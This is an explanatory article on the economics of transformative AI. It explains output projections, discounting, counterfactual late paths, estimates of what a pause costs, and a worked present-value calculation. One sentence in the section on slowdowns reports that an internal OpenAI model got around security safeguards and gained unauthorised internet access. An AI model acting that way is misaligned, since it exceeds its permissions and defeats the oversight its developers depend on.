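# Estimating the present-value gain from reaching transformative AI earlier

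## The question and the economic ideas it needs

The present-value gain from reaching transformative AI earlier is an estimate, in today's dollars, of how much more the world would produce if AI powerful enough to change economy-wide growth arrived now rather than some years from now. Estimators project world output for each arrival date, discount future output to its present value, and subtract the total for the later date from the total for the earlier one.

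A comment on *What is the market value of AGI?*, a poll on the forecasting site Manifold, states the method most plainly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The commenter was unsure what to compare sudden AGI with, and suggested "The actual world that will eventually get AGI anyways in ~5-10 years?" The commenter then assumed that AGI arrives today and that annual growth in world output rises to about 30 percent over about five years. World output would then multiply several times before the date when the commenter expected AGI anyway. After discounting modestly for the delay, at a rate that rises a little as growth speeds up, the commenter estimated that having AGI now would add "a bit over $100T" of value. The commenter suspected that this was too low, though not necessarily by a factor of ten. The poll's five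 answers ranged from less than $10 trillion to more than 10^18 dollars (a million trillion), and the commenter chose the middle one, $100 trillion to $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion).

This comparison already contains most of the method's parts. The world that gets AGI today is the early path, and the world that gets it in five to ten years is the late path. The years between the two arrivals are the arrival gap (N), and the five years of rising growth are the takeoff length (T). Because AGI arrives on both paths, the $100 trillion is the value of having it sooner, not the value of having it at all.

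### Gross world product and how it grows

Both paths are projections of gross world product (Y), the market value of everything the world produces in a year, corrected for inflation. It is the sum of all countries' gross domestic products (GDPs). *Gross Domestic Product for World*, a data series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data website, includes the World Bank's definition of GDP as the value added by every producer in a country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Value added is the value of what a firm sells minus the value of what it bought from other firms, so the flour in a loaf counts once, at the mill, and not again at the bakery. Our World in Data describes the same total as the income that people earn by producing things. A dollar of extra output on the early path is therefore also a dollar of extra income for somebody, though the total doesn't show who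 receives it.

The present level of world output, written Y0, is about $128 trillion. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) charts the latest forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), from October 2026, which put output for 2026 just above that figure.

That number is in current dollars at market exchange rates, and both choices affect it. In the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, world output rises from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026, an increase of almost 7 percent. Real growth, weighted by the same exchange rates, is 2.6 percent. The rest of the increase comes from price rises and currency movements. A projection over ten or twenty years has to exclude them, so that a dollar in 2040 buys what a dollar buys now.

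Measured world output also depends on the exchange rates used. A haircut costs far less in Lagos than in Zurich, so at market rates the cheaper one counts as less output. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by using rates that equalise the price of a common basket of goods. On that basis, the IMF's April figure for world output in 2026 is $222.8 trillion. An estimator who builds both paths as multiples of today's output will get an answer about three quarters larger by starting from this figure instead of the market-rate one, with the same assumptions about AI. The Manifold commenter did not specify a starting level.

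Output grows by compounding: each year's increase is a percentage of a total that already includes the earlier increases. After t years at a growth rate g,

Y = Y0 × (1 + g)^t

Output that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, 70 divided by the percentage growth rate is a good approximation. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026. That figure weights countries by purchasing power, which gives fast-growing poorer countries more weight, so it is a little higher than the figure at market exchange rates. The table compares it with two faster rates, with output starting at $128 trillion in each case.

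| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Multiple of today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 22.7 years | $174 trillion | 1.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | $332 trillion | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $1,765 trillion | 13.8 |

The bottom row grows faster than the comment's early path, which reaches 30 percent growth only after a climb. When the growth rate changes from year to year, the yearly factors multiply, so 10 percent growth followed by 20 percent gives 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32, or 32 percent over the two years. The table still gives a fair idea of why estimates in this field are so large, because ten years of growth at 30 percent is almost four doublings, far more than ten years at today's rate would add.

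### Present value and expected value

A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, if only because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime. Present value is the amount today that is worth the same as a given amount later. The discount rate (r) is the yearly rate of the markdown. At 5 percent, a rate chosen here only for the arithmetic:

- $100 due in one year is worth 100 / 1.05 = $95.24 today.
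- $100 due in ten years is worth 100 / 1.05^10 = $61.39 today.

To find the present value of a stream of payments, one discounts each year's amount separately and adds the results. Suppose that one year from now the early path is ahead of the late path by $10 trillion, and the year after that by $20 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the two gaps are worth $9.5 trillion and $18.1 trillion today, so the present-value gain over those two years is $27.7 trillion. The comment's abbreviation "NPV" stands for net present value, which is the present value of what one gains minus that of what one gives up, in this case the late path.

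Growth raises the present value of future output, and discounting lowers it. If output grows at 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, the present value of each year's output is 1.30 / 1.05, or about 1.24, times that of the year before. Another commenter on the Manifold page objected that the value of AGI is infinite, and that the value of a market without AGI is also infinite in the long run but accumulates more slowly. The arithmetic is correct whenever output grows forever at least as fast as the discount rate, because the yearly terms never shrink and their sum has no limit. Subtracting the path with later AGI from the path with earlier AGI may not give a finite answer either, because the dollar gap between them can keep widening after AGI has arrived on both. An estimate therefore needs a last year whose output it counts, called the horizon (H), or some other reason for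 the sum to stay finite.

Investors do the same calculation with profits instead of output. In Fortune (2026), the economist Basil Halperin argues that faster growth from AI would raise interest rates, which would reduce the present value of a company's future profits. AGI could therefore, in theory, lower the price of some technology shares. The Manifold commenter allowed for a similar effect by letting the discount rate rise with growth, but how far it should rise is disputed.

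Halperin also argues that competition between the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic might leave them like Uber and Lyft, earning money but with nothing like the profits of Google or Apple. The "market value" of AGI in the poll's title, if it means what investors would pay for the companies that own it, could therefore be modest even if world output rose sharply. The commenter answered a broader question by counting the addition to everyone's output, whoever earns it.

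The comment also calls its figure an expected value, which is an average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $50 has an expected value of $5. Nobody knows when AGI would arrive on the late path, so a full calculation works out the gain for each possible date and then averages the gains. Using a single middling date is quicker but gives a different answer. If AGI is equally likely to be five or ten years away, output growing at 30 percent a year would multiply by 3.7 or 13.8 before it arrives, for an average of 8.7. Over the average wait of seven and a half years, output would multiply by only 7.2. The average of the two outcomes is higher because compounding adds more output in later years than in earlier ones. The comment describes growth up to a "median timeline", the date AGI is as likely to arrive before as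 after, and doesn't make clear whether the commenter averaged over other dates.

### AGI and transformative AI

Forecasters and companies do not agree on what AGI is. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives three definitions. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google requires AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while a Microsoft statement describes AGI as often seen as the point at which AI can match people at all tasks. AI may match people at most tasks years before it matches them at all tasks or outperforms them. The paper also mentions a financial test, under which ChatGPT would have to generate $100 billion in profits before anyone could declare AGI. That is less than a tenth of one percent of gross world product, so an AI system could pass the test without visibly changing the growth of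 the world economy.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect, whatever the system's design. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It refers to AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Coefficient Giving's companion note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, stresses that this is a much more extreme change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that, by this definition, some systems could transform society without human-level cognitive abilities.

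"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to quantify, so forecasters use definitions that are easier to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that they often define transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, or as the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. Ten times the present growth rate of 3.1 percent is 31 percent, close to the 30 percent that the Manifold comment calls "transformative levels". Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a labour-market threshold. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer, after trying it out, would hire it without knowing that it was a machine. By his definition, transformative AI has arrived once AI passes the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

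A present-value calculation depends on AI's economic effect, because growth is the quantity that goes into the sum. Someone who starts from AGI must also assume that AI with those abilities would speed up the economy by a particular amount. The Manifold commenter made this assumption explicitly. An estimate becomes unreliable when it takes an arrival date from a forecast that uses a loose definition and a growth rate from a model of full automation, because the two then describe different events, and full automation may come much later.

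### Who needs the number

This estimate is most immediately useful to governments and AI companies weighing a slowdown. Slowing down replaces the early path with the late one, so the present-value gain becomes the value of the output the world gives up by waiting. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, until at least January 2027. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that going slower puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to pace the frontier of AI but opposes a halt. *We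 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the "great benefits" of AI as one reason, alongside the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had listed some of those benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and much faster economic growth. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause as soon as possible and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The disagreement is mostly about danger and China, but both positions are incomplete without some idea of how much output would be lost by a year of delay.

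Funders do the same calculation when they ask what it is worth to bring a benefit forward. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) projects average income in developing countries along two paths, one where the boost from AI arrives at once and one where it arrives ten years later, then discounts both at 4 percent a year and takes the difference. By this estimate, each year of faster adoption is worth about $42.6 trillion. The post converts the gain into the equivalent of 115 million lives saved, using the funder's standard method for valuing income, which makes it comparable to the gain from a health grant. The post comes from a grantmaker who funds efforts to speed up growth in poor countries and wants to know how that work should change if AI takes off. A funder of scientific research could ask the same question about any project that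 might bring transformative AI, or its benefits, a few months closer.

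## The counterfactual: earlier than what?

Any dollar value for AGI is a comparison with some other future. The comparison gives AGI's total value if AGI never arrives in that other future, and the present-value gain from reaching it earlier if it arrives N years later. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same assumptions about output and discounting, but the total can be many times larger.

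### Having AGI at all and having it sooner

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated the total value of human-level AI. He supposed that it could give everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a developed country would call respectable. He took this, "somewhat arbitrarily", to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, or about $100,000 a year. World output would then rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, Russell put the present value of the extra $674 trillion a year at roughly $13.5 quadrillion.

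The arithmetic is right. A fixed amount A, paid every year forever and starting one year from now, has a present value of

A / (1 + r) + A / (1 + r)^2 + A / (1 + r)^3 + … = A / r

With A = 750 − 76 = 674 and r = 0.05, this comes to $13,480 trillion, which Russell rounded.

The formula also assumes that the extra income arrives in full immediately and never changes, and that world output without AI stays at $76 trillion forever. The flat baseline matters less than the immediate arrival. If output without AI grew at 3.1 percent a year, it would reach $750 trillion after 75 years. Counting the gap between output with and without AI only until then lowers the total only to about $11.5 quadrillion, because a dollar 75 years away is worth less than three cents today. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives $9.4 quadrillion if the technology phases in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion if it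 takes twenty.

The same numbers also give a value of earliness. If AGI arrives N years late instead of never, the world loses only the first N yearly payments, which are worth

(A / r) × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^N)

Delaying AGI by one year costs $642 trillion, by five years $2.9 quadrillion, and by ten years $5.2 quadrillion. The $13.5 quadrillion figure applies to a choice between getting AGI and never getting it, and is 21 times too large for a project that brings AGI one year closer.

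Other published totals need the same care. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with Russell, puts the potential economic value at $15 quadrillion. Dividing the whole $750 trillion by 0.05, without first subtracting present output, gives that figure, though Russell may have rounded up. A note in *Human Compatible* mentions a far larger estimate from I. J. Good, who popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good valued human-level AI at one "megaKeynes" or more. A megaKeynes is a million times the worth of John Maynard Keynes's contributions, or about $2.2 million trillion in 2016 dollars. Good based the estimate mainly on AI's potential to keep the human race alive indefinitely, and later wondered whether the value should be negative.

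The same distinction applies to policies. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a moratorium, which aims to prevent AGI for the long term, from slowing, which buys time for technical and political preparation. A permanent moratorium gives up the total value of the output, while slowing gives up the value of getting it earlier. The difference shrinks as the delay gets longer, since a 40-year delay already gives up 86 percent of Russell's total.

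### Three late paths

In Russell's example, the extra income from AGI is the same every year, so a delay loses only the extra income from the years missed. If AGI instead raises the growth rate, income on the early and late paths can still differ long after AGI has arrived on both. The size of that difference depends on what kind of late path the estimator assumes.

A shifted path has the same growth rates as the early path, N years later. On a catch-up path, growth after the late arrival is faster than it was on the early path, because chips and knowledge accumulated during the wait, and the late path eventually rejoins the early one. On a path with a permanent shortfall, growth after arrival is slower than on the early path and the gap keeps widening. This could happen if the rules that caused the delay stay in force after it ends.

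The table compares the three for an arrival gap of five years. Output starts at $128 trillion. On the early path it grows at 30 percent a year from the start, with no takeoff period, which exaggerates the amounts but keeps the comparison simple. On each late path it grows at 3.1 percent for five years and then at the rate shown. The discount rate is 5 percent, and the count stops after year 15.

| Late path | Growth after year 5 | Output in year 15 | Years behind the early path in year 15 | Present-value gain |
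|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 30% | $2,056 trillion | 4.4 | $10.6 quadrillion |
| Catch-up | 46% | $6,552 trillion | 0 | $4.3 quadrillion |
| Permanent shortfall | 20% | $923 trillion | 7.5 | $12.5 quadrillion |

In each row, only about $0.7 quadrillion of the gain comes from the five years when only the early path has AGI. The rest comes from the ten years after AGI arrives on the late path. The Manifold commenter described growth only up to the date when AGI would have come anyway. If the commenter's sum also stopped there, it left out most of the gain on a shifted path, which may be why $100 trillion seemed too low.

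The shifted path ends up 4.4 years behind rather than five, because five years of ordinary growth raise output about as much as seven months of growth at 30 percent. From year 5 on, the early path has 3.2 times the shifted path's output in every year, so the gap in dollars keeps growing. A later horizon therefore raises the gain relative to the shifted path and the path with a permanent shortfall. It doesn't change the gain relative to the catch-up path, because the two economies already have equal output by then.

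The best argument for catch-up is that AI progress could speed up after a delay. *We're not ready* warns that governments might ban large training runs without restricting algorithms, hardware or improvements to already trained models, and that progress after such a ban could be "much faster than the default". But even if the late path catches up in AI capabilities, its output will still lag, because it has yet to build the factories, power stations and robots that the early path built during the five-year delay. This is why the catch-up row assumes ten years of growth at 46 percent. Complete catch-up looks unlikely within a decade or so, which makes a shifted path the more sensible default.

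### When the late arrival date is uncertain

The examples so far use a single value of N, and no forecaster is that sure. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a single date leaves out most of what forecasters believe. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then 2030. Kokotajlo gave such AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within about a year and a 10 percent chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later.

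An estimator can average the gain over such a forecast by choosing a typical N for each period. The table does this in two ways, both with a 5 percent discount rate. One column uses Russell's fixed $674 trillion a year. The other assumes 30 percent growth against a 3.1 percent baseline and counts output only until AGI arrives on the late path. The values of N are rough midpoints, and the 20 years in the bottom period is a guess.

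| Arrival on the late path | Probability | N | Gain, fixed extra income | Gain, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 1 | $0.6 quadrillion | $0.03 quadrillion |
| Next term | 35% | 4 | $2.4 quadrillion | $0.4 quadrillion |
| The term after | 13% | 8 | $4.4 quadrillion | $2.1 quadrillion |
| Later | 24% | 20 | $8.4 quadrillion | $44.9 quadrillion |
| Average | | 7.5 | $3.6 quadrillion | $11.2 quadrillion |

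Kokotajlo's median date corresponds to N = 4. With fixed extra income, the average gain is 1.5 times the gain at that date, and with 30 percent growth, it is 27 times the gain at that date.

Part of the difference comes from the forecast's long tail of late dates, which makes the average wait of 7.5 years almost twice the median. The rest comes from compounding, which makes the late dates dominate the average gain. When the extra income is fixed, discounting makes each further year of waiting cost a little less than the year before, so the average gain is $3.6 quadrillion, compared with $4.1 quadrillion if the wait were known to be 7.5 years.

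The average in the 30 percent column is unreliable because almost all of it comes from the bottom period. Changing the guess there from 20 years to 15 cuts the average from $11.2 quadrillion to $3.8 quadrillion, and few people would want an estimate to depend on two decades of 30 percent growth. Counting gains only up to a fixed horizon limits this problem. With a 15-year horizon, a counterfactual arrival in 20 years, in 50 years or never gives the same gain, so the total value of transformative AI equals the value of reaching it earlier.

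Forecasts have changed since March, and they differ widely. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, gave as its biggest reason an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Ord puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) reports that in July he still thought it was likely a decade away.

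In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts gave a much later date, with a median of 2050 for the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. With Russell's fixed extra income, increasing the arrival gap from one year to 24 raises the gain from $0.6 quadrillion to $9.3 quadrillion.

Different definitions don't explain the gap between these dates. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compares several groups' definitions. The panel's AGI has to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. That is easier than matching top experts at virtually everything, yet the panel's date is later. Some of the gap may come from the wait for a majority to agree, but most of it looks like real disagreement about the pace of progress.

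The last 18 months of AI progress count against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results over that period and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate. An estimator could reasonably keep 2050 in the distribution without treating it as the middle.

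The early dates are also conditional, because the AI Futures Project decided this summer that its forecasts would describe what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. An estimator who wants the world's actual late path has to add the expected slowdowns to these forecasts, including those that Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun.

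### A pause as the same comparison in reverse

When evaluating a pause, the early path is the fastest feasible development, and the gain from earlier arrival is the output that the pause gives up. Whether the pause also lowers the risk of catastrophe is a separate question. The arrival gap is shorter than the pause if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, and longer if development resumes under tight rules.

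The cost also depends on what keeps growing. On 1 September 2026 Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much of AI's benefit the world would lose per unit of time if it stopped or heavily slowed frontier training. To make the question concrete, Guthmann imagined that anyone could download the weights of models as good as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra. People could still do a good deal with them:

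- fine-tune them, using perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year
- improve the software that connects them to tools and to other programs
- build new workflows and new kinds of company around them
- run data centres more efficiently.

Guthmann then asked how much less GDP and AI capabilities would grow over one year, five years or longer. Nobody seems to have replied with a number.

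Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, had published an estimate for a similar case in May. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028 by restricting data centres above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Progress in AI capabilities slows by a factor of five, then resumes at half the speed it would have without regulation.

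Much AI activity continues in this scenario too. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, which makes computing power cheaper, so people use more of it for inference (running finished models). McCluskey expects robotics to add about as much to the economy as it would have without a pause. He thinks AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy, and that the remaining engineering is ordinary enough that a pause would slow it only a little.

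McCluskey assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30 percent by 2040. He says this is closer to what markets would predict in 2028 than to his own forecast, and he thinks growth could be faster. He puts interest rates in 2029 at about 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without regulation. On these assumptions, the AI revenue lost by 2040 has a present value of $112 trillion. The table gives his revenue figures for selected years. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how much earlier the no-pause path reaches the revenue that the pause path reaches in each year.

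| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with a pause | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 1.0 |
| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 1.8 |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion | 3.5 |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $26.0 trillion | 5.5 |

This shortfall is permanent, although the pause lasts two years. If the paused path only ran two years late, AI revenue in 2040 would equal the no-pause figure for 2038, $101 trillion, which is almost four times McCluskey's $26 trillion for the paused path. The two-year delay would therefore account for about $100 trillion of the $175 trillion in revenue lost in 2040, and half-speed progress after the pause accounts for the rest. The $112 trillion thus includes the cost of a decade of later regulation as well as the cost of the two-year pause.

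Discounting also has a large effect on the total. The yearly losses add up to $543 trillion without discounting. Reducing that to $112 trillion takes a constant discount rate of roughly 14 to 18 percent a year, depending on whether the losses are discounted to 2026 or 2028. At 5 percent, discounted to 2028, the losses would be worth about $334 trillion.

None of these totals measures lost world output. When a firm replaces a contractor with an AI service, AI revenue rises, but part of the increase is money the contractor used to earn. But a customer may also produce much more with AI than the service costs. The totals could therefore overstate or understate lost output, and McCluskey doesn't present them as a measure of it. His model also gives an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value. The AI companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause, so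 they can't lose nearly that much.

McCluskey's own main result is that the S&P 500 drops 27.8 percent immediately and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. Shares in companies outside AI fall 12 percent and then recover almost completely. The length of the pause hardly affects the immediate fall in the index, which is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one.

Another input, the share of AI's near-term economic value that requires new frontier training runs, comes close to Guthmann's question. McCluskey sets this share at half. The immediate fall is 22.2 percent if the share is a quarter, with most of the value coming from existing models, and 31.2 percent if it is four fifths.

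## The calculation, step by step

The comparisons so far added up the gap between the two paths one year at a time. Replacing that sum with an integral gives short formulas for the simplest cases and shows when the total is infinite.

### The gain as an integral

Let Y_early(t) and Y_late(t) be world output t years from now on the early and late paths. The present-value gain is

Gain = ∫ from 0 to H of [Y_early(t) − Y_late(t)] × exp(−rt) dt

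The bracket is the gap between the paths at time t, in dollars a year. Multiplying it by exp(−rt), which is e (about 2.718) to the power −rt, discounts the gap to today's value. The integral adds up the discounted gaps from now until the horizon H.

Discounting by exp(−rt) is the same as dividing by (1 + r)^t, except that the rate compounds continuously instead of once a year. Output growing at a constant rate g is likewise Y0 × exp(gt). The difference between continuous and annual compounding matters little at low rates. Over a year, a continuously compounded rate of 3 percent raises output by 3.05 percent, but a rate of 30 percent raises it by 35 percent.

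*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) applies this integral to developing countries. It is the technical note behind Coefficient Giving's estimate of what slow adoption of AI would cost them. The calculation multiplies income per person by population and covers 5.4 billion people over 25 years. With a ten-year delay and a 4 percent discount rate, the income lost has a present value of $1.25 quadrillion. That is about 55 years of these countries' present combined income, which is about $23 trillion a year.

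### How far apart the paths end up

Suppose that both paths have the same baseline growth g0 and receive the same boost from AI, N years apart. Let b(t) be the boost t years after AI arrives. It starts at zero, climbs during the takeoff and then stays at B. Output depends on all the growth that has accumulated so far, so

ln Y_early(t) = ln Y0 + g0 × t + (all the boost from 0 to t)

ln Y_late(t) = ln Y0 + g0 × t + (all the boost from 0 to t − N)

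Subtracting the second line from the first removes the starting level, the baseline growth and the boost that both paths have already had. What remains is the boost from t − N to t, the N years' worth that only the early path has received. Once both takeoffs are over, the boost is B throughout those years, and the remainder is B × N. The ratio of early to late output therefore settles at

Y_early / Y_late = exp(BN)

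The takeoff length T doesn't appear in this formula. A slow takeoff delays when the ratio settles (year T + N) but doesn't change its final value. With a boost of 27 percentage points and an arrival gap of five years, the ratio is exp(1.35), or 3.9 (3.2 with annual compounding). In Latham-Proença, the boost is 16 points and the gap is ten years, so the ratio is exp(1.6), or almost 5.

The ratio stays constant only if the boost does. Latham-Proença lists other possibilities. If the boost fades on both paths, the late path is still boosted after the early path has slowed down, so the ratio returns to 1. If the boost keeps increasing, so does the ratio. The late path could also grow faster than the early one for a time and close the gap, for example by copying ideas that anyone can use for free.

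### Two short formulas

The integral simplifies when the late path is a shifted copy of the early one and output is counted over an infinite horizon. Let V_early be the present value of all output on the early path, and let V0 = Y0 / (r − g0) be the present value of all output if AI never arrives. The formula for V0 assumes that the discount rate r is above the baseline growth rate g0.

The late path consists of N years of ordinary output followed by a copy of the early path. The economy keeps growing during the wait, so the copy is larger than the original by a factor of exp(g0 × N). It also starts N years later, so discounting reduces it by exp(−rN). Adding the two parts and subtracting the total from V_early gives

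Gain = (1 − exp(−(r − g0)N)) × (V_early − V0)

The second bracket is the value of having AI at all. Having it sooner is worth a fraction of that value, which depends only on how many years earlier AI arrives and how far the discount rate exceeds baseline growth. With a discount rate (r) of 5 percent and baseline growth (g0) of 3 percent, the fraction is 2 percent if AI arrives one year earlier and 9.5 percent if it arrives five years earlier.

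**A single jump in output.** Suppose AI multiplies output by m as soon as it arrives, and growth then returns to its old rate. V_early is then m × V0, and the gain is

Gain = (m − 1) × Y0 × (1 − exp(−(r − g0)N)) / (r − g0)

For one year, the gain is very close to (m − 1) × Y0. If AI doubles world output (m = 2), getting it a year earlier is worth about one year of present output, or $128 trillion. The late path makes the same jump N years later and then matches the early path, so the gain comes only from the N years between the two arrivals. Any horizon after the late arrival therefore gives the same answer.

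Russell's estimate fits this case, with no baseline growth and m equal to 750 / 76, or about 9.9. The shortcut gives a gain of $674 trillion for reaching transformative AI one year earlier. The previous figure of $642 trillion was lower because that calculation assumed each year's income arrives at the end of the year.

**A permanent rise in growth.** Suppose instead that AI raises growth from g0 to g1 immediately and forever. V_early is then Y0 / (r − g1), provided that g1 is below r, and the gain is

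Gain = Y0 × (1 − exp(−(r − g0)N)) × (1 / (r − g1) − 1 / (r − g0))

The gain from reaching transformative AI one year earlier is about Y0 × (g1 − g0) / (r − g1), where g1 − g0 is the increase in the growth rate and r − g1 is the margin by which the discount rate exceeds the new growth rate. The table gives the exact gain for one year, assuming 3 percent baseline growth and a 5 percent discount rate.

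| Growth after AI (g1) | Years of present output | Gain from one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.99 | $127 trillion |
| 4.5% | 2.97 | $380 trillion |
| 4.9% | 18.8 | $2.4 quadrillion |
| 4.99% | 197 | $25.2 quadrillion |
| 5% | infinite | infinite |

One extra percentage point of permanent growth is worth as much as doubling output. Raising g1 from 4.9 to 4.99 percent makes the gain about ten times larger, although no forecaster could tell those two rates apart. Higher growth also puts more of the gain in the distant future. At 4 percent growth, half of the gain comes more than about 70 years from now, and at 4.9 percent, half comes after about 700 years.

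### When the sum is infinite

Once AI has arrived on both paths, the dollar gap grows at g1, and discounting shrinks it at r. The gain is therefore finite only if g1 is below r.

Y0 / (r − g1) is the value of the early path only when r is greater than g1. When r is less than g1, the formula still produces a number, but the number is meaningless. For example, 30 percent growth and a 5 percent discount rate give −$137 trillion for one year, an error that is easy to miss because the size looks reasonable.

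Investors faced this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, because the standard formula for the price of a share whose dividends grow at a constant rate is also a payment divided by (r − g). Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014) explain in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* that David Durand showed in 1957 that valuing such a share resembles the St. Petersburg game, an old gambling puzzle. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The prize doubles whenever the probability halves, so each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected winnings. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play. In the share version, dividend growth corresponds to the doubling prize, and discounting corresponds to the falling probabilities.

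Eisdorfer and Giaccotto attribute the paradox partly to the assumption that growth never slows. In their model, a company's dividends can grow very fast at first, then drift towards a lower long-run rate. The share price is then finite under much looser conditions and depends far more on the long-run growth rate than on the present one. Likewise, 30 percent growth in world output for a few decades doesn't make the gain infinite if growth later falls below the discount rate.

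But their reason for expecting a slowdown is that fast-growing companies attract competitors, as IBM and Microsoft did. That doesn't apply so easily to the world economy, which has no competitors. It would have to slow down for some other reason, such as a shortage of land, energy or materials.

Toby Ord reaches the same limit by a different argument. He points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that discounting at a constant rate keeps a sum over the future finite only if something stops value from growing exponentially. He avoids this problem by considering only futures that end.

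### The base case

The worked example uses these inputs:

- present output (Y0) of $128 trillion
- baseline growth (g0) of 3 percent
- growth on the early path that climbs in a straight line to 30 percent over five years (T = 5)
- an arrival gap (N) of five years
- a discount rate (r) of 5 percent
- a count that stops when AI arrives on the late path (H = 5).

The baseline of 3 percent is a round number between the IMF's two measures of growth. The IMF expects growth weighted by purchasing power to rise to 3.4 percent in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected in April that growth at market exchange rates, the basis for the $128 trillion, would slow to 2.4 percent by 2031. Using 2.5 percent instead of 3 would change the result below by less than 1 percent.

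During the takeoff, growth rises by 5.4 percentage points a year, so after t years it is 0.03 + 0.054t. Adding up that growth from 0 to t gives 0.03t + 0.027t², and therefore

Y_early(t) = 128 × exp(0.03t + 0.027t²)

Y_late(t) = 128 × exp(0.03t)

The table gives the two paths at the end of each year, in trillions of dollars a year.

| Year | Growth on early path | Early output | Late output | Gap | Discounted gap |
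|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 128 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.4% | 136 | 132 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 151 | 136 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 19.2% | 179 | 140 | 39 | 33 |
| 4 | 24.6% | 222 | 144 | 78 | 64 |
| 5 | 30.0% | 292 | 149 | 143 | 112 |

Integrating the discounted gap over the five years gives 1.29 years of present output, or $165 trillion. More than half of this comes from the fifth year. In the first two years, having AI makes little difference to output because the economy has barely begun to speed up.

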